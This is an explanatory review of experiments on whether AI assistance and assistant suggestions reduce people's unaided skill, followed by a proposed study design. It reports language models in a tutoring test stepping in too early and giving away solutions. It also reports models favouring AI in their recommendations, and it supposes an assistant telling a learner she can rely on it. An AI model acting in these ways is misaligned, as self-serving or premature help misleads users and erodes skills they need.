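Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only if a person thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. The averages for people who could request AI advice imply that they answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% wrongly, which would lose them about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents.

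The participants' mistake was to trust this AI on these questions. Someone who has mostly had good answers from assistants might reasonably expect another one, and when mistakes carry no penalty, a doubtful answer is at least as good as a blank. The experiments therefore don't show that a usually accurate assistant would reduce people's willingness to admit ignorance as much. The participants' very high confidence is harder to defend, because they had seen no evidence for the AI's answer.

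### Why people who ask are a poor comparison

People who ask for advice are a self-selected group, so comparing them with people who see it automatically may not settle the question. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 126 of 200 participants requested advice every time they could, and 16 never did. Lower confidence in oneself and higher confidence in the AI were both associated with requesting advice more often and with making plans closer to the AI's.

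Suppose 100 people face a question on which the assistant is wrong. Fifty are unsure of themselves, and 80% of them accept the wrong advice if they see it. The other fifty are confident, and 20% of them accept it. If everyone sees the advice, 40 unsure people and 10 confident people accept it, or 50% of the whole group.

Now suppose people have to ask for the advice, and 45 of the unsure people and 10 of the confident people do. They accept it at the same rates as before, so 36 unsure people and 2 confident people are misled, or 69% of the 55 who asked. Advice on request now looks more dangerous than default advice, even though having to ask didn't make anyone more or less critical of it. It also misleads fewer people, 38 instead of 50, because many confident people never see it.

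To find out how automatic advice and advice on request affect people differently, researchers have to randomly assign people to get one or the other, then compare everyone in the two groups, including those who never press the request button. That comparison shows how many people are misled under each design, but not whether asking makes a person more critical of the same advice, because fewer people in the request group see it. To test that, researchers could ask people whether they want the advice, then randomly show or withhold it.

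Studies also need some of the advice to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compares an AI that advises on all eight tasks with one that advises on six. All the advice is correct, which keeps its quality equal between the groups, but the experiment can therefore measure only acceptance of correct advice.

Buçinca and colleagues randomly assigned people to see advice immediately or press a button for it, and some of the advice was wrong. Their result favours the forcing designs as a group, so it is some evidence for asking first, but a larger experiment would have to test the button on its own.

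### When the assistant recommends itself

An assistant can also give bad advice about when to use it. Someone learning Spanish might ask whether to memorise verb endings, and the assistant might reply that there is no need because it can always translate. The learner may find this hard to judge, and the company that makes the assistant has an interest in the answer. A search found no experiments on whether people accept such advice uncritically.

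The closest evidence is about how language models recommend AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for five ranked recommendations on what to study, which career to follow, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, but in only 41% of those about investment. The researchers don't call this bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

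Trabelsi and colleagues' test of salary estimates is better evidence of a bias. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the models' estimates by about 10%, while the real jobs with AI titles paid 2.7% more than similar jobs without them. The researchers also cite work in which models preferred algorithms to human experts.

A model that overrates careers in AI won't necessarily tell a Spanish learner to rely on it for translation. The researchers also did not test whether anyone followed the recommendations. An experiment on self-recommendation would need tasks that people do better without the assistant, so that accepting its help is clearly a mistake. The Spanish learner's mistake might show only months later, when she has to speak Spanish without the assistant.

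## Skill after the assistant is taken away

To find out what the Spanish learner lost by skipping her verb endings, someone would have to test her speaking without the assistant. Researchers have run similar tests with chess players, students, programmers and people solving puzzles online. Two of these experiments are especially relevant to the question about suggestions, because they changed how easily people could get help and then measured what they could do alone.

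### A button that reveals the best move

Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess club members for 12 weeks of training on an online platform. The players had trained for at least a year, about half were 18 or younger, and they could earn up to $150 in bonuses, according to Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*.

*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the platform, describes the help players received. Everyone played against a chess engine set to their level. At important positions, an alert told players that there was a best move to find, without showing it. After they moved, the platform either confirmed their choice or showed the move they had missed and explained it. A randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move before they played.

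Players without the button improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%. The button group did better during training games, when they could press it, but worse when tested alone. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap was still there weeks after the training ended.

Summaries disagree about how much help each group got. Both groups had the same alerts, and one also had a button for on-demand help, so PYMNTS's *Wharton Study Finds Structured AI Improves Learning More Than On-Demand Help* is wrong to report that they had the same overall amount of assistance and differed only in when they could use it. However, the button group played 24% fewer training games, so they probably saw fewer alerts.

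A rough calculation suggests that they still got more help in total. Their requests rose from about five a game in the first week to 11 in the last, or perhaps eight on average. If the platform gave A alerts per game, then for every 100 games that the other group played:

help without the button = 100 × A

help with the button = 76 × (A + 8)

The totals are equal only if there were about 25 alerts per game. By the end, players were pressing the button every three or four moves, so a game lasted roughly 33 to 44 moves. That would mean an alert on more than half of all moves, which seems unlikely because the alerts were meant for critical positions.

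The experiment therefore shows what happens when players who already get alerts they didn't ask for can also get answers on demand. Because both groups got the alerts, it doesn't show that proactive help works better than reactive help. That comparison would need one group with only the alerts and another with only the button, with both revealing the same amount of information.

The result also fits one half of the definition of dependence better than the other. Glessmer reports that both groups learned more than players who never had the platform, so the button group may still have been better off than if they had never used it. (Nobody assigned those outside players at random, and people who join a training programme may be keener to improve.)

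There is stronger evidence that players wanted to rely on the button less but didn't. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis writes that they knew they were relying on it too much. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of the button group chose no tips at all, the group's most common answer. A rise in requests for tips would be weaker evidence on its own, because the engine adapted to each player and may have become harder to beat.

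Playing fewer games can explain part of the lost learning. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, which accounts for 15 points of the 34-point gap. Many players said that pressing the button made training less rewarding, which may be why they played less.

The researchers attribute the rest of the gap to requests for help on positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. Asking for help with trivial or far too difficult positions did little harm. This makes sense, because a player learns little from struggling with a position they could never solve. But players chose when to press the button, so this finding is less certain than the overall gap. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less from having the button, but stronger and weaker players lost about the same amount.

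### When asking becomes cheaper

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how easily participants could ask AI for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles that involved ordering six objects according to five rules. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again.

In the middle phase, some people had no AI. The others had a simulated AI that was always right. They could click as often as they liked, and each click showed them the correct position of one randomly chosen object. A click cost either 2.7 or 1.5 cents, and a solved puzzle earned 15 cents.

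| | No AI | Requests at 2.7 cents | Requests at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average requests | – | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Improvement, in correct objects per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle after the AI had gone | 92 | 87 | 112 |

Because the researchers assigned the prices at random, any real differences between these columns are effects of the price or of having AI at all. The doubling in requests is uncertain, though, because a gap that large in the expected direction would appear in somewhat fewer than one in ten experiments even if price made no difference. The finding that the cheap group improved less than the group without AI is about equally uncertain.

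The difference in speed is much clearer. People who had paid 1.5 cents for help took about 25 seconds longer per puzzle afterwards than people who had paid 2.7 cents. However, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly, and comparing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will show a clear gap by chance. This is some causal evidence that cheaper help leaves people slower later, but it needs testing in a larger experiment.

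Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for help at least once did worse alone afterwards, with 3.42 correct objects a minute compared with 3.86 for everyone else. This doesn't show that asking for help caused the difference. People may have asked because they found the puzzles harder, and the other group combines 42 people who had no AI with 33 who had it but never asked.

### Fractions, reading and code

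Other experiments compare people who had an assistant with people who had none. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of these online, recruiting 1,222 people and analysing the results of 1,058. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar while they worked through a set of problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could answer or skip.

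| Last three problems | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. Along with a simple attention check, this rule removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping could be due to chance.

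The six-point gap may come from missed practice rather than from anyone forgetting how to subtract fractions. People without AI had just done 11 more fraction problems by themselves, so they may have improved while the others stayed the same. The others would still be worse off than if they had never had the assistant, but they could probably catch up easily.

Motivation may also matter. Participants received the same pay however well they did, so someone who had typed "answer?" 11 times had little reason to start calculating. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring by comparison. They tested people straight after removing the AI, so the effect could have faded soon afterwards. Wu and colleagues paid people 18 cents for each puzzle they solved alone at the end, so indifference is a less likely explanation in their study.

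Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who used an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. According to Wu and colleagues' summary, the assistant weakened their grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code. Engineers need these skills to check what an assistant has written, so losing them could also make overreliance more likely.

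*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, is the best-known school experiment, and it found the same pattern among roughly 1,000 high-school math students. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the assistant.

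AI help that improves people's work does not always harm their later performance without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), randomly chosen students got early access to two AI tools for learning mathematical proofs. They got higher marks than other students on homework they did with the tools, but the two groups' marks were not detectably different on the next exam, which everyone took without AI.

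Much longer studies exist, but they are not experiments. The Decoder describes a study of 26,000 students in which homework scores rose by 18% and closed-book exam scores fell by 20% within six months of a student's first use of AI. The full drop in entrance exam scores took about two years to appear. The researchers compared the change in each student's scores with the change among students who had not yet started using AI. If students turned to AI because they were already falling behind, some of the drop would have happened anyway. But if the delay is real, experiments that last an hour or a week could miss most of the harm.

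### An experiment in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on that topic. Some could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in front of them, while the others could use only ordinary sources. All of them then took a five-question test without help. About a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without help.

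Students in the control group scored 56.3% on the first test, and those with access to AI scored 6.7 points higher, a difference of a third of a question per student. A week later, the advantage was 5.1 points, about three-quarters of the original gain. Students who had earlier had AI also wrote second essays that were better in style and more relevant to the question.

Contractor and Reyes express the first gain as 0.27 standard deviations. The standard deviation, which measures how widely scores are spread around their average, was about 25 points here (6.7 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 25). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 would take a student from the middle of the group that had no AI to about the 61st percentile of that group.

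Standard deviations make it possible to compare tests with different scales. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the losses were 0.45 standard deviations for the first set of fractions, 0.20 for the second and 0.42 for reading. The comparison is only approximate because luck plays a large part in a five-question test, which spreads out the scores and makes the same change in knowledge look smaller in these units.

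Only 68% of the students who were allowed to use AI did so. If permission had no effect on the rest, those who used it gained an average of 6.7 ÷ 0.68, or nearly 10 points. Some of the gain on the first test may not be learning, because students with AI broke the rules more often during that test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that rule-breaking explains a modest share at most.

Access to AI did not change how long students spent on the task, but they spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and looking things up. They also enjoyed the work more. The test was about the topic, carbon capture, so the extra reading meant they spent more time on what the test measured. In the fractions experiments, by contrast, people handed over the same kind of work that they had to do alone a few minutes later.

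### Does the help replace the person's reasoning?

Most of these researchers suggest, in similar terms, that people learn by reasoning through a problem, so help harms learning when it replaces that reasoning and may improve learning when it supports it. This could explain why the results differ, but much of the evidence for it comes from comparing people who chose to use AI in different ways.

In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61% of people with the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% said they used it mainly for hints or clarification, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65%, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who hadn't used it solved 89%.

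People who ignored the AI worked alone throughout, just as the control group did, yet the control group solved only 77%, 12 points less. Ignoring the AI can't have improved anyone's skill at fractions, so the people who ignored it were presumably more able or more determined to begin with, although their scores on the easy opening test were not clearly different. Such differences could also explain the 11-point gap between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

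Contractor and Reyes classified about half of their AI users as working with the AI, mainly by asking it to explain things, and about a third as having it do the work. Those who worked with it kept their gains on the test a week later. Among students who had AI draft their essays, the improvement in quality disappeared when they had to write alone. The students chose how to use AI, though, and those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the subject.

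In their experiment on the price of requests, Wu and colleagues adjusted for people's initial skill and found that the share of time people spent thinking before they asked predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. An extra minute of independent work out of 20 went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. The researchers point out that this is only an association.

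Randomly assigning different kinds of help provides stronger evidence. The school mathematics experiment included a second version of GPT-4 that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* that its safeguards largely removed the harm. That supports the explanation, though it doesn't show that the second version improved learning.

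*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment, complicates matters. In it, 132 people solved the same kind of puzzle and could ask for help once per puzzle. Depending on the group, a request revealed the position of one object or of three. Six objects can be arranged in 720 orders. Revealing one position leaves 120 possible orders and revealing three leaves 6, so the larger hint replaced far more of the reasoning.

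Help that reveals less may not always be safer. Once the AI was taken away, the group that had seen one position did worse than people who never had AI, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.08). The group that had seen three positions showed no clear difference from people without AI, and had solved puzzles faster while they had help.

Results within that group varied widely with starting skill. People who started above the median finished with 5.19 correct objects a minute, compared with 4.82 for similar people without AI. Those who started below the median finished with 2.63, compared with 3.36. The weaker solvers also asked for help earlier and more often. Generous help may therefore have suited people who used it sparingly and held back those who needed the practice most.

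A hint that reveals a position gives away part of the answer but teaches nothing about how to find the rest. Advice such as "start with the object that appears in the most rules" would reveal less of the solution and might help with every later puzzle. Later skill may therefore depend on whether people can reuse the help on other problems, as well as on how much of the current one it leaves them to do.

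INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* makes a related distinction between attention signals, which flag an important decision without recommending anything, and action signals, which recommend what to do. The chess alerts were attention signals, and the button gave action signals. The players who had only alerts learned the most, even though the alerts did part of the work of spotting important moments for them. They were tested alone, without alerts, so the alerts don't seem to have left them helpless.

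### Assistants that step in too early

Whether an assistant leaves room for reasoning depends partly on when it steps in. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in the role of a teacher. A small language model played a student working through 1,500 problems in mathematics, programming and brain teasers. Four larger models read its reasoning 50 characters at a time. At each point they could wait or send one message, after which the student carried on.

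The larger models stepped in on 90% of problems, after seeing an average of only 18% of the student's reasoning. Two of them intervened nearly every time the student would have found the answer alone. When the models were instead given the whole attempt and its outcome, they stepped in on 54% of problems and almost never when the student had been right. Much of the unnecessary help therefore came from intervening before the student had finished.

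Fifty people recruited online did the same job on 30 of the brain teasers:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Share of the reasoning read first | 74% | 24% |
| Stepped in when the student would have succeeded | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that nearly gave the solution | 30% | 45% |

People also sometimes told the student that it was on the right track, which the models never did.

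The models' frequent interventions made some sense. Their messages turned a wrong answer into a right one about 26% of the time, and a right one into a wrong one about 5% of the time. The simulated student solved only 14% of brain teasers alone, so a teacher who assumed it needed help would usually have been correct. The set-up also didn't penalize interruptions. Telling the models to intervene only when truly necessary made little difference.

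The experiment also can't show whether people learned less. Teo and colleagues gave the student new problems that needed the same skills, and the models' help made no clear difference to its scores. But the student was a language model reading a record of its last attempt. That is a poor substitute for a teenager who has spent ten minutes stuck on a problem, because a model doesn't get bored, lose confidence or wait for the answer. The people playing teacher were not trained teachers, and today's strongest assistants are newer than the ones tested. The results are best taken as evidence of what models tend to do when nobody has designed them to hold back.

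### What this implies for suggestions

None of these experiments varied whether an assistant suggested a use for itself, so what follows is an inference from how they changed how easy help was to get and what it contained.

A suggestion makes it easier to ask for help, much as the lower price did in the puzzle experiment. If saving about a cent was enough to make people ask more and learn less, a well-placed suggestion might do the same. Unrequested help takes even less effort, because the person doesn't have to ask.

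But asking an assistant already takes little effort. Most people in the second fractions experiment used the AI mainly for answers without a button prompting them, and a "Solve it" button would only have saved them from typing one word. A suggestion probably adds more when people don't know the assistant can do a task, or when they would have struggled for a while before thinking to ask. In the second case, it would remove the independent effort that was associated with better learning in Wu and colleagues' results.

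The effect should also depend heavily on what the suggestion offers. A crude way to put it is:

practice lost = chance of accepting × share of the reasoning replaced

Suppose a student is subtracting fractions. An assistant might offer her a hint about the next step, an explanation of the method or the finished answer. The numbers here are invented:

| Suggestion | Chance of accepting | Reasoning replaced | Practice lost |
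|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me a hint" | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| "Explain the method" | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| "Solve it" | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The hint gets twice as many clicks as the answer but takes away a fifth as much practice. The formula leaves out what the student learns from the help itself. When she reads an explanation, that learning could more than make up for the lost practice. The formula also treats all practice as equal, but the chess results suggest that losing practice on problems just within reach does the most harm.

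Suggestions might even protect skill. Someone about to ask for a finished essay may see "Explain the three main barriers to carbon capture" and click on that instead. If she then writes the essay herself, she learns more than she would have from her original request. How often this happens depends on which requests the suggestions replace. A company that measures success by finished tasks has more reason to suggest a complete essay than an explanation.

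Help also has to come at the right time. An assistant that behaves like the models in Teo and colleagues' test will offer the finished answer to a student who was two steps from finding it. If it waited until she had made an attempt, she would get more practice, and the assistant would have more information about what she had misunderstood.

### Skills people can afford to lose

Nobody in the chess clubs would have been content to let the button play for them, because they wanted to be good at chess. For many other tasks, people care only about the result. Few people mind that they can't work out a square root by hand, and someone who uses an assistant to format a list of references may be glad never to learn the rules.

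Take again the invented person who scores 80 with an assistant but whose unaided score has fallen from 60 to 52, and suppose that the whole fall is lost skill. If the assistant is available for a share q of their work, their average is higher with the habit than without it when:

80q + 52(1 − q) > 60

This holds whenever q is above about 29%, so on these numbers even a real loss of skill is worth accepting unless the assistant is unavailable most of the time.

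The sum treats every occasion as equally important, though they seldom are. A hillwalker who has lost her map-reading skills may need them only once in ten years, when her phone dies in fog. Contractor and Reyes cite evidence consistent with a loss of skill among doctors who perform endoscopies, after AI became a routine part of their work. If the AI failed during an examination, the patient would suffer for a choice that the doctor or the hospital had made. Working with AI can also build skill, and Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which it helped customer-support workers learn.

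Some skills are risky to lose because other skills depend on them. Liu and colleagues argue that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if fractions seem like something to leave to a calculator. An adult who already knows algebra loses much less by becoming slow at fractions. The participants in their experiments were adults, so the loss of skill matters mainly if it also happens in children.

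People may also need a skill to judge the assistant's work. A cook who has forgotten how to halve three-quarters can't tell when an assistant has halved a recipe wrongly, though he will find out when the cake tastes strange. A software engineer who can't debug may not find out about a mistake until customers complain. As assistants become more reliable, fewer people will have to catch such errors, but people will also get less practice at catching them.

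It also matters whether the person chose to give up the skill. A woman who decides never to do her own accounts again may have good reasons. Another might accept one suggestion after another, each for a task too small to think about, and discover at the end of the tax year that she no longer knows how her business makes money. She never decided to give up that understanding, though her accounts may be just as accurate.

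## How to test whether suggestions cause dependence

The business owner who lost track of her accounts might have lost track of them anyway, by asking for the same help unprompted. To find out whether suggestions made a difference, researchers would have to compare people like her with similar people whose assistant made none, then see what each group could do alone. A search found no experiment that did this with any suggestion feature. Each of the usual designs covers only part of the path:

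| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How often people use an assistant, and for what | Whether they could manage without it or want to use it less |
| Surveys and dependence scales | How people see their own use | What caused it, and whether their skills changed |
| A/B tests on clicks | Whether a suggestion feature changes clicks or use | Whether the change affects skill or is welcome |
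| Random access to AI | Whether having an assistant changes later unaided work | Which way of using it caused the change |
| Random kind of help | Whether answers and hints have different effects | Whether suggestions lead people towards either |

Conversation logs cover the most people. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, draws on over four million conversations. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that such logs show the task and the output, not whether the person could have done the task alone.

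### What dependence scales measure

A dependence scale is a questionnaire whose answers add up to a score. Researchers usually write a long list of statements, ask people how far they agree with each, and drop the ones that don't fit the rest. *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale* (Alkan, Boduroğlu and Yıgıter, 2026) describes a scale that began with 30 statements and ended with 11, after six studies with 1,333 people. The 11 statements cover preoccupation with AI, harm from using it, and discomfort without it. The developers left out tolerance, a standard sign of addiction that means needing more and more of something, because people may use AI more efficiently over time without needing more of it.

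Alkan and colleagues translated the scale into Turkish and gave it to 640 people. The answers were consistent with one another, but the researchers did not compare the scores with any outside measure. Consistency alone proves little, because almost everyone would give similar answers to "I feel anxious when the chatbot is down" and "I worry when I can't reach the chatbot", whether or not they had lost any skill.

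When researchers compare dependence scores with use, they often rely on people's own reports of how much they use AI or other technology. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, surveyed 386 people in Spain. On the part of the scale about tasks and decisions, which runs from 6 to 36, people who used AI several times a day averaged 18, and those who used it less than daily averaged 13.5. Some of that gap could arise because the same people reported both their dependence and their use. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, a study of 495 adolescents, social media addiction scores had an association of 0.15 with self-reported use but only 0.06 with use recorded by their phones.

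The scales may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. The 74 who called themselves dependent disagreed, on average, with the statements in existing dependence scales. Many of those scales come from research on other addictions, whereas the participants associated dependence with constant use, saving time, and handing over their thinking. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies, one of which borrowed items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Almost all the studies used questionnaires, and only one used an observation rubric.

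Some statements do cover half of the definition of dependence used here. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) includes "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success." People who agree report reliance they want to reduce but haven't. But people can't reliably report how well they would now do a task if they had never used an assistant.

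A better check would take the assistant away from people who score high and low for dependency and see who struggles. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) did part of this by having ten South Korean workers keep diaries during four days without AI. It included only people who used AI often and scored high for dependency, so there were no low scorers for comparison.

### Why random access does not reveal which use did the harm

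Fan sorts the evidence on skill into three tiers by what researchers assigned at random. In the strongest tier, which includes the school mathematics experiment with two versions of GPT-4, they assigned the kind of help people got, such as answers or hints. In the middle tier, which includes the fractions experiments, they randomly chose who got an assistant and let those people use it as they liked. In the weakest tier, they only observed what people did.

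An invented example shows the problem with the middle tier. Researchers give half of their participants an assistant, then test everyone without it. People who never had it average 70, and people who had it average 65. Within the second group, half mostly asked for answers and averaged 55, while the other half mostly asked for explanations and averaged 75. Two quite different accounts fit these results:

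| | Asked for answers | Asked for explanations | Everyone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after using AI | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| **If both halves were equally able** | | | |
| Score they would have had without AI | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Effect of AI | −15 | +5 | −5 |
| **If weaker students asked for answers** | | | |
| Score they would have had without AI | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Effect of AI | −5 | −5 | −5 |

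Random assignment lets the researchers infer that the whole group would have averaged about 70, but not how each half would have scored, because participants sorted themselves into those halves. A test at the start would help, but it could miss differences in motivation.

Assigning the kind of help solves most of this problem, but students may still use that help in different ways. One may click through hints until the answer appears, while another who gets the answer straight away may work out why it is right. Fan therefore recommends recording whether each person does the thinking themselves, as well as which version they have.

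### An experiment that covers the whole path

A company and outside researchers could test suggestions in five steps:

1. Recruit new users who agree to take part. Give them an unassisted test and ask how they would like to use the assistant. Existing users are less suitable, because they would remember what earlier suggestions had taught them.
2. Randomly give each person one of three versions for several months. One makes no suggestions. Another offers to do tasks, as in "Build this chart for me". The third offers to teach them, as in "Show me how to build this chart". The underlying model is the same in all three.
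3. Use logs to count each person's active days and the number of different kinds of task they bring to the assistant.
4. Set a few tasks in which some of the assistant's advice is wrong, to measure overreliance. Then remove the assistant and repeat the unassisted test with new problems, both straight away and some weeks later.
5. Ask people which uses they are glad of and which they want to reduce. Return the assistant, and compare what they do over the next month with what they said they wanted.

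If people whose assistant offered to do tasks perform worse alone than people who saw no suggestions, the suggestions have left them less skilled. If the two groups perform equally well but more people in the first group want to use the assistant less and fail to, the suggestions have caused the other form of dependence. If people in the first group use the assistant for more things, keep their skills and are glad of the extra use, the suggestions have been useful without causing dependence.

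The teaching version helps separate the effect of suggestions from the effect of what they offer. If its users are as active as those who get offers to do tasks, but perform better without the assistant, the company could keep suggestions and change their content. The teaching would need to be practical, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those who received only prompts to reflect were much less likely to revise their work than those who received direct feedback. Several assistants already have learning modes that could serve as the teaching version, but as of mid-2026, Fan had found no public evaluation of what people learned from any of them.

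All three groups have an assistant, so the experiment measures only the dependence that suggestions add. Measuring the total dependence an assistant causes would require a fourth group with no assistant, and few people would agree to go without one for months.

A recent experiment shows why the third step needs logs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' recorded use did not clearly differ. The smaller sample could have hidden a real difference, or people may have overestimated how much they had cut down.

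Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may never have joined. By the end, 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group had dropped out. Because dropout was so uneven, the people who remained in each group may no longer have been comparable.

### Suggestions as a random encouragement

The same experiment could also help show whether using an assistant more reduces skill. Researchers can't easily make people increase their use for six months, and people who choose to do so differ from those who don't. An encouragement design avoids this problem by randomly encouraging some people to use the assistant more while leaving everyone free to choose. *Generalized Encouragement-Based Instrumental Variables for Counterfactual Regression* (2024) gives a medical example in which researchers studied how smoking affects birth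 weight by randomly encouraging doctors to advise pregnant women against smoking.

Spotify's *Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing* applies the idea to software. Everyone has a feature, but only a random group sees a banner for it. Suggestions in an assistant already work like such banners. If they affect skill only by changing how much people use the assistant, then:

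effect of use on skill = (average skill with suggestions − average skill without) ÷ (average use with suggestions − average use without)

If suggestions raise use from 10 to 12 active days a month and lower the average test score from 70 to 69, the estimated effect is −1 ÷ 2, or half a point lost for each extra active day a month. This estimate applies only to people whose use changed because of the suggestions, so it doesn't cover someone who would have opened the assistant every day anyway.

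The assumption that suggestions work only through use can easily be wrong. For example, extra use might do no harm, but the suggestions might interrupt people's thinking, so that they learn less from their own work and the average score falls by a point. The formula would still give a loss of half a point per active day, even though use didn't cause it. A suggestion can also teach without adding to use, since someone might read "Check that the rows add up first" and do so without clicking, so the calculation should exclude the teaching version.

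Suggestions might also lead people to request finished work instead of explanations, without changing how often they ask. Skill could then fall while active days stay the same, and the formula would divide by almost zero. A denominator that small is realistic, since ByteDance's new starters raised active days by less than 0.2%. Stronger encouragement would change use more, but Spotify warns that intrusive encouragement is also more likely to affect people in other ways.

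The formula further assumes that suggestions don't drive anyone away. Suppose they lead 12% of people to hand over a task, costing each of them 5 points of skill, and annoy another 2% into taking the task back, which gains each of them 30 points. The average change in skill is:

0.12 × (−5) + 0.02 × 30 = 0

The formula would put the effect of handing over the task at zero, although doing so harms everyone who does it.

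Directly comparing the groups with and without suggestions requires none of these assumptions. It measures the total effect of suggestions on skill, which is what someone deciding whether to switch them off needs to know. The ratio is worth calculating only to find out whether use itself reduces skill.

### How many people it would take

A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups of equal size is:

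people per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

With that many people, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size at the usual 5% threshold. Suggestions are hard to test because most people may ignore them. If 5% of users change their behaviour and each loses 0.4 standard deviations of skill, roughly the loss in the reading experiment, the average effect is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02. Each group then needs 16 ÷ 0.02², or 40,000 people.

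| Share of users who change their behaviour | Average effect, if each loses 0.4 | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 0.004 | 1,000,000 |

About 250 people per group completed Zhao and colleagues' experiment, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.25. An experiment of that size would probably find no effect in the 5% case, but that result wouldn't be evidence that suggestions are harmless.

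The test at the start can reduce the number of people needed, because it accounts for earlier differences in skill. If scores on the first and last tests correlate at 0.7, the number falls by about half, to 20,000 per group. Dropout raises it again. Testing people also costs far more than counting clicks. Zhao and colleagues paid $22.25 to each person who completed all their surveys, and at that rate 80,000 people would cost about $1.8 million.

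Only a large AI company, or researchers working with one, could realistically run the full experiment. Alibaba gave each version of its image suggestions to millions of users, so finding 40,000 would not be hard. OpenAI has combined company records with outside research before. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) covers more than 3 million conversations, a survey of over 4,000 users and a 28-day trial with 981 people. But a company has little reason to publish evidence that a popular feature harms its users, so it would need to agree in advance to let outside researchers publish the results.

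Researchers without a company's help could run a narrower version. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension to block AI websites, and a similar one could hide conversation starters and follow-up buttons, though not in phone apps. Offers at the end of an answer would be harder to remove because they are part of its text. If the researchers recruited people who had just started a job that involves spreadsheets, perhaps a quarter would respond to suggestions about charts and formulas, and 1,600 people per group would then be enough. The result might be quite different for people who have made charts for years.
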